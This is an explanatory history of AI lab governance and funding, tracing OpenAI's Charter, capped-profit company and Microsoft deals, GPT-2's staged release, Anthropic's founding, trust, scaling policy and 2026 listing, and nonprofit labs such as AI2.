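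At the trial, OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether he had been deceived. Musk's last message to the founders in 2018 makes it hard to believe that he expected donations to be enough. On 26 December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change, that even several hundred million dollars would not help, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

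## OpenAI's Charter, the capped-profit company and Microsoft, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018, about two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published a Charter promising to put humanity ahead of its own staff and backers. It then began raising the billions that Musk had said it needed. In March 2019 it moved most of its employees into a company that could take investors' money, and four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. By September 2020 OpenAI had declined to release its best language model to the public and had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to it. OpenAI's leaders defended these steps as ways to pay for the mission and carry it out safely, but critics thought the need for money had begun to change the mission.

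### The Charter's four principles

OpenAI's mission, according to its Charter, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others build it.

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Humanity can't sue to enforce one, so OpenAI was mainly telling employees and future investors that their interests ranked below humanity's. OpenAI also warned that it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Altman was already planning to take outside investment with capped returns, as Zilis had told Musk.

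In its section on long-term safety, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Doing so could end a dangerous race between labs. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

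OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a rival was close enough, careful enough and had the right values. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to raise this question. Brockman and Sutskever feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis and were unlikely to consider his lab value-aligned, so the promise might not have covered DeepMind.

The "Technical leadership" principle works against this by requiring OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge. A lab at the frontier gives its competitors a reason to hurry, and the Charter has no rule for slowing down before a rival is close to building AGI.

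OpenAI promises in the Charter's "Cooperative orientation" section to work with other institutions, and says it currently publishes most of its research. It expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in the future. Sutskever had privately told Musk much the same in January 2016. The Charter does not mention keeping research secret in order to sell it.

### How binding the Charter was

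The Charter by itself was a policy statement on a website, but OpenAI took it seriously internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reports that Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review found in 2020 that employees' pay depended on how well they adhered to the Charter. After OpenAI set up its company in 2019, every investor and employee also had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.

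These agreements protected OpenAI from its investors. Anyone who sued because OpenAI had stopped competing and helped a rival would already have agreed to terms that undercut much of their case. The agreements were much less useful against a board that neglected the Charter. The signers stood to gain if the company put profit first, so in practice the nonprofit's directors had to hold themselves to the Charter.

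### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) said in March 2019 that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that balanced raising capital with serving its mission. So it created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit governed the company as its general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, who contributed in return for part of the profits. Around 100 people worked for the company, while the nonprofit also ran educational programmes and policy initiatives.

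The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the business. Three of its eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. The other five, Hoffman, Karnofsky, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. Only a minority of directors, so at most three, could hold a financial stake at a time. When the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote, including on any decision to pay out profits. If all three employees held stakes, the five outsiders would decide.

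On paper this settled the 2017 argument, because no single person controlled the company. Altman had said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted this remark against OpenAI's plans to restructure. In 2019 he could fairly have said that the new company was consistent with it, because investors were buying a share of the returns but no control.

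The voting rule had gaps. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, along with the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and OpenAI did not say whether this gave Hoffman a stake. Someone also had to decide which votes involved a conflict, and most big decisions involve one in a company that needs billions of dollars from investors.

### The cap in numbers

OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it.

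TechCrunch used the same $10 million figure to explain why some people were worried. Feldman and colleagues quote an Observer article that called the cap so high that "it might as well not exist". DeepMind's early investors made about 50 times their money when Google bought it, so a cap of 100 times would not have reduced their returns. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the month OpenAI announced the structure, the AI researcher Irpan (2020) also compared the cap to the returns from early investing.

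OpenAI had already said that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. Nearly all of that value would go to the charity if OpenAI built AGI, but the charity might get nothing from the cap if OpenAI only became a very successful software company. People's opinion of the cap therefore depended a good deal on whether they expected OpenAI to build AGI.

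The Observer's criticism looks wrong in hindsight. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. An investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion, and whose share was never diluted, would have passed the limit of 100 times the original stake. But the cap could do little about pressure for profit before investors reached it, because until then they gained from every extra dollar just as shareholders in an ordinary company do.

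OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Microsoft's cap was probably below 100 times its investment. Documents that OpenAI gave investors reportedly limited the total payout to its earliest backers, including Microsoft, to about $100 billion, and a cap of 100 times on Microsoft's first $1 billion would have allowed it to receive that whole amount. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise, and OpenAI abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate.

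### Microsoft's $1 billion

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would in return become its exclusive cloud provider and its "preferred partner" for turning the technology into products. According to Microsoft (2019), the two would also build new supercomputing technology together, and OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

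The deal brought Microsoft a prominent customer (*Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The New York Times that much of the money would eventually come back to Microsoft (*Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*). OpenAI lost little by this, since it wanted the money largely for compute, but it became dependent on one supplier. In 2016 Musk had refused even to promote Microsoft's products in exchange for cheap computing.

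In March, OpenAI had said it was concentrating on research, "not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make a return. In July it still thought building a product "would mean changing our focus", but it now intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs.

### The AGI clause

The word "pre-AGI" referred to an unusual condition under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Until then, Microsoft could profit from everything OpenAI made. The condition fitted the Charter, since a lab with a primary duty to humanity could hardly promise AGI to one company. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, according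 to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

The board had no precise test for AGI. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but when Brockman announced the Microsoft deal, he described it as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human. A machine could excel at science and still be unable to do most paid jobs. Microsoft had reason to want a more precise test, because OpenAI could free itself from a partner by declaring AGI early.

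In 2023 the companies agreed on a financial test for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison reprints, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This tied the clause to the profit cap. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors their maximum return, so the clause that was supposed to keep AGI out of Microsoft's control now also protected Microsoft's return.

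The test was still vague. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes it as a requirement to generate $100 billion, but the reported wording requires only that the systems be able to, which somebody would have to forecast. Fletcher and Khan also argue that such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity about what a system can do. That seems right for Microsoft, which stood to lose from a declaration of AGI, but OpenAI had the opposite incentive.

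In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), the agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. This removed most of the clause's original purpose. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

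Six months later, even those consequences had largely gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI did not say outright that it had dropped the AGI clause, and its announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods. But Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied, and they are probably right, since the payments and the main licence now run to fixed dates whether or not anyone builds AGI.

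### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI acted on the Charter's warning about publishing within a year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with several believable paragraphs, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It cited the Charter and called the decision an experiment, adding that OpenAI was not sure the decision was right.

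Sutskever had expected secrecy to make sense as AGI approached, but OpenAI was already withholding a far weaker system because spammers and propagandists might misuse it.

Some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't continue sustainably unless researchers consider how others will misuse their models. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on the decision but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence of them.

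OpenAI then released larger versions in stages so that it could study the effects of each before publishing the next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this staged release.

| Date | What OpenAI made available | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale |
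| May 2019 | GPT-2 with 355 million | Less risky than the full model, and many others could already build one like it |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 with 774 million | It had studied misuse and benefits with outside researchers |
| November 2019 | The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model was only slightly more convincing |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, with 175 billion, through an online service only | Revenue, the cost of running the model, and control over misuse |

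The research gave some grounds for concern. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it was becoming less useful. When the Cornell researchers asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to publish the full model.

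It is hard to tell whether delaying the full release of GPT-2 prevented any harm or the danger had been small all along. The release counts against the suspicion that OpenAI had withheld the model for commercial reasons, because OpenAI gave it away four months after Microsoft invested, when it had good reason to keep anything it could sell.

### Karen Hao's report

Hao published her article on OpenAI in February 2020, after three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others. She concluded that OpenAI did not behave in private as it claimed to in public, The Next Web reported. She thought competition and the pressure to raise money had eroded its ideals of transparency and collaboration, and that it had become obsessed with secrecy, its image and its employees' loyalty. Many current and former employees would speak only anonymously,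 some because they feared retaliation.

Musk responded by calling for transparency and regulation, according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. He added that his confidence in OpenAI's research director Dario Amodei "for safety is not high".

*Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)* is a discussion among effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk. Nobody in it pointed to a reply from OpenAI, but several people defended the lab. One agreed with the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati that the article had the tone of a hit piece without revealing anything to justify it. Another found the tone harsher than the content but thought two criticisms were fair: people will expect a lab called OpenAI to be open, whatever its Charter says, and the lab did exaggerate. As an example of exaggeration, this reader cited the Microsoft announcement, in which OpenAI wrote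 of a computing platform "which will scale to AGI" without adding "we hope".

Hao's general charge is hard to check because so many of her sources were anonymous. But OpenAI's own statements support the part about money, and OpenAI soon provided more evidence of this.

### GPT-3, from the API to Microsoft's licence

In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that gave approved customers access to GPT-3. Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back, while the model stayed under OpenAI's control. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it. In March 2019 OpenAI had said its focus was exclusively on research, but TechTalks concluded that the lab was becoming, at least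 in part, a product company.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. It said the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also argued that GPT-3 was so expensive to run that publishing it would help only larger companies, whereas smaller ones could afford the API. Lastly, OpenAI could cut off a customer who used GPT-3 for harassment or spam, but it could not take back a published model.

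Some evidence supports the safety argument for releasing GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2024) later described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its newer models. The hackers could have continued undetected if they had been running their own copies. But the control over access that lets OpenAI block hackers also lets it charge users. Because safety and revenue both favoured the API, the decision on GPT-3 doesn't show which mattered more.

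Safety is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's GPT-3 deal with Microsoft. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model for use in its own products. OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and emphasised that API customers would keep their access. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) complained that a lab meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". That overlooks the API's other users and the tens of thousands of people who had applied for access. A fear of misuse might justify licensing the model only to companies OpenAI trusted, but it doesn't explain licensing it to only one, and neither company gave it as the reason. Four years earlier, OpenAI had told the IRS that it would make its research free to the public and had no plans for commercial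 products.

That December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, was leaving.

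## The 2020 departures from OpenAI and the course of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they founded Anthropic early in 2021. They wanted the new lab to give safety more weight, but they set it up as a company rather than a charity. They later gave a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic the power to elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic was taking in more than $5 billion a month by the time it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its critics say that it has dropped its most demanding safety promise and that the trust is weaker than it looks.

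### Who left OpenAI

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the company's seven official co-founders as the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan and McCandlish had measured how reliably language models improve as they get bigger. Clark had run OpenAI's policy work, and Olah studied what happens inside neural networks. Paul Christiano, who had led some of OpenAI's safety research, also left in January 2021, but he started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

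The parting was polite in public. OpenAI said it supported the group, whose new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei later explained in interviews that his group had been unusually confident that models would keep improving with more compute and that size alone would not make them safe. In 2025 he was harsher and told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that there was no point in doing good work for a leader who was not honest or sincere.

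### The quarrels behind the split

A 2026 Wall Street Journal account, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, added much more detail. It was based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. According to the account, the conflict began years before GPT-3. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

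After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, which Daniela Amodei was helping to lead. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Amodei would get a promotion and as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and had agreed "not to denigrate projects" that others wanted to pursue.

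The truce lasted a few months. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which included Daniela's husband, Karnofsky. They denied it. When Altman said that another executive had told him so, Daniela called the executive into the room, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela of creating bureaucracy to get her own way, which Altman called "tough but fair". When Altman later asked Dario to stay, Dario replied that he would need to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

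Brockman also came to see a basic difference of principle between the two labs. In 2016 he had argued that AI's makers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei and Karnofsky preferred to tell the government first.

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he did not leave because of Microsoft, although many people assumed so. Microsoft had obtained its exclusive licence to GPT-3 three months before he left. Amodei had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and he objected to how OpenAI commercialised its models, not to its doing so. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave an example in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing partly on Amodei's private notes. In 2019 Amodei had asked Altman to protect the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. He then found a clause in the Microsoft contract that would let Microsoft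 block mergers. By his account, Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman told the magazine that he didn't remember this.

Most of the quarrels in the Journal's account concerned power, credit and who could work with whom, so safety cannot be the whole explanation. But these quarrels are hard to separate from safety, because someone who believes that AGI could be catastrophic has good reason to care whether the person in charge of it keeps his promises. The accounts also come from people who now run rival companies. The split did not rule out a reunion. In 2023, Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about a merger, according to Sutskever's deposition, which Drew describes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

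### Why Anthropic became a company

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI labs into two kinds. A "market" company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, while a "public-good" company studies the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He classed OpenAI as a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the founders chose a commercial company over a charity, even though the lab was three-quarters public good. They believed that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, and that selling products helps pay for them. They also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy Anthropic's safety practices, and expected rivals to notice only a lab that succeeded technically and commercially. They had also seen how little OpenAI could raise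 from donors. Anthropic raised $124 million from investors in its first year, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI risk.

Because Anthropic started as a company, it also avoided a conversion like OpenAI's. It had no charitable assets to move and no donors who could claim it had misled them, and it could offer its staff shares from the beginning. But it lacked the protection of charity law.

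### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders did not think that becoming a public benefit corporation was enough, because the company's directors would still answer only to shareholders. The founders wanted some directors to answer to people who did not own the company.

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the company's first investment documents in 2021. In 2023 they replaced the committee with the trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. This stock let the trust elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and a majority within four years. The 2023 investors got their own board seat at the same time.

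The trust has places for five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic. The board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve renewable one-year terms. The first group included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from that group, and one place was empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

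The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Before the listing, its choices were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force allowed the chief executive to break a tie. The trust's delay in filling the fourth seat therefore gave Amodei the deciding vote.

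One of the trust's four seats also comes with a condition, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the listing. The board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can refuse to approve the trust's choice of a "designated" director, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats if the founders and the employees both oppose it.

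The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. They do not approve new models, and they cannot vote on ordinary shareholder business. Anthropic must notify them before certain major steps, including, according to loops, handing over a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a reading of an earlier charter, found that they would get five days' notice before a sale of half the voting power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, however, reports that the trust can block major decisions. Anthropic's own description mentions only notice, so the trustees can probably block decisions only through the directors they elect.

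### How shareholders can change the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to undo. It expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other shareholders, but it also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

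Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted this omission and another unexplained term, which lets the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement. If the threshold were low, a few large investors could abolish the trust as soon as they objected to it.

The charter is somewhat reassuring because it has no clause allowing shareholders to override the trust, and the trust must agree before its special stock can convert to ordinary stock. But loops concluded that the failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, so outsiders could not read the main rule for dismantling the trust, though most of the rules protecting it were public.

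### From a withheld chatbot to Amazon and Google

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research but did not release it, to avoid speeding up the race between labs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed.

The delay is the clearest early case of Anthropic giving up money for its principles. Anthropic may have given up the position that ChatGPT later took. But the delay did not prevent a race, and Anthropic had fewer reasons to wait the next time.

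Anthropic also needed much more money. Google invested about $300 million around the beginning of 2023, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September and another $4 billion in November 2024. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, so some of their money comes back to them, much as Microsoft's did from OpenAI. They got less control than investors of that size usually expect. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that after the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in shares without ordinary voting rights.

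### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. ASL-3, for example, covers models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The board has to consult the trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent.

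| Revision | What changed | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added clearer capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Allowed up to six months between some tests instead of three. Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below | A year's experience had shown the need for flexibility, and dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
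| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help states with weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two | To make clear which abilities require more than ASL-3 protection |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | It considered protection against them to be beyond the ASL-3 standard |
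| February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause on its own whatever competitors did. Added regular risk reports, some outside review and a public list of safety goals | If careful labs stop and others continue, the least careful set the pace. Some safeguards also need action by governments or the whole industry |

Some of the early revisions corrected rules that had proved clumsy, and the new thresholds made the policy stricter in places. The May 2025 change is harder to defend, because Anthropic made it just before it first applied the ASL-3 standard.

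The revision of February 2026 removed the central promise. Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab does little good if its rivals carry on is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. It also resembles Altman's original case to Musk for starting OpenAI. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose by stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the prospectus that October. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

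### The public offering

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and published the document on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) updated the accounts through September. The nine-month operating loss was $1.26 billion, less than 4% of the $33.2 billion in revenue, so Anthropic needed money from the stock market for purchases it had promised to make rather than for its current bills. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports spending commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. This is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

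The public offering raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale. With the extra shares the underwriting banks could buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders before the listing to approve a special share for the seven co-founders. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public's votes. The share disappears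 once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust kept its main power through the listing. Under the amended registration statement, it still elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board, and its share has no expiry date. It still has no general vote and no claim on the profits. Once the founders' share is gone, the trust will have more influence over board elections than anyone else. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover by outside investors harder.

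Anthropic also put about 5% of its stock, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

### Whether the structure has held

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it promised the trust a majority by 2027 and granted it in February 2026, before the listing, when investors might have demanded its removal. Amazon and Google put in billions of dollars without getting ordinary votes. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors, and Delaware law lets a PBC's board turn down profits for its mission. Anthropic has also taken expensive positions where a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. Early in 2026 it quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of AI in war, lost its right to do business there and sued the government.

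Critics object to how Anthropic has used this freedom. It kept its voting arrangements but dropped the promise to pause, and nobody has shown that the trust resisted. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its membership supports his view, since Christiano, the trustee who knew most about the technical problem, has left, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz also found that the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He read the company's central business plan as using AI to improve AI, which was also the Singularity Institute's plan in 2000. Anthropic says it must achieve this or lose to its rivals.

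Investors have not captured Anthropic's board, as its defenders say, but the critics are right that the company gave up its promise to pause. Investors did not need to control the board for this to happen. Anthropic's managers need enormous amounts of compute to stay at the frontier, and they decided for themselves that staying there mattered more than keeping the promise. The trust could object only by choosing different directors, and for one of its four seats it may need the support of employees, many of whom own stock. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned four days later because the staff revolted and investors objected.

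## Labs that stayed nonprofit: AI2, EleutherAI and LawZero

OpenAI's founders turned to investors because they thought donors would never pay for frontier research, and Anthropic's founders agreed. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), EleutherAI and LawZero have stayed nonprofit and, like MIRI, have no investors. They show that a lab can survive without becoming commercial. But none of the three has built a language model as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, and AI2 and EleutherAI have lost many of their leading researchers, mostly to companies.

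### AI2 and Paul Allen's money

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started AI2 in Seattle in 2014 to find ways AI could help with some of the world's biggest problems, and chose the computer scientist Oren Etzioni to run it. AI2 says it works "for the common good". It never promised to build AGI, so its staff could spend years on a search engine for scientific papers without neglecting its mission.

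Allen's company, Vulcan, paid for the institute at first, and his estate took over after he died in 2018. Most of its support now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions Allen left, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Tax returns in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* show that AI2's spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024. Contributions made up at least 99% of its revenue in each of those years.

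This money let AI2 pay well, which OpenAI's founders had struggled to do. In 2024 AI2 paid its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, $2.1 million and four senior researchers more than $700,000 each. But it needed Allen's heirs and trustees to keep giving, because its own net assets at the end of 2024 were $81.5 million, less than seven months' spending.

AI2 has no shares to offer its staff, but they can leave to start companies in which they own shares. Farhadi co-founded the best known of these companies, Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He worked at Apple, then returned to lead AI2 in July 2023. AI2 also ran an incubator for start-ups. These companies gave some researchers a chance to get rich while AI2 remained a nonprofit, but they provided little of its research funding, at least from 2021 to 2024.

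### Open models and outside grants

AI2's best-known work is OLMo, a family of language models first released in early 2024. Companies that release a model usually publish only its weights, the values of its parameters after training. AI2 also publishes the training data, the code and the evaluation tools, so outsiders can trace a model's behaviour back to the way AI2 trained it. A company that sells access to its models would show competitors how to build them if it published the same material.

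The largest version of AI2's *Olmo 3*, announced in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth of GPT-3's 175 billion, although better training methods have made it much more capable than GPT-3. In an interview that AI2 (2026) published in May, its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said projects like this showed that a lab could be open and "still operate at the frontier". But Nathan Lambert, who left in June after working on OLMo for more than two years, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with others of their size. Lambert's account is more convincing because he was proud of the work and had no reason to play it down. He thought OLMo mattered because it let many other researchers ask precise questions about training, and he had recently met graduate students at a leading university who were building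 on it.

AI2 has also raised money outside the Allen fortune. The US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science. The Gates Foundation's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a grant of $750,952 to improve public understanding of AI. Bishop's *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (2026) reports that Google is giving AI2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. AI2's corporate funders can't demand a return on their money or elect its board.

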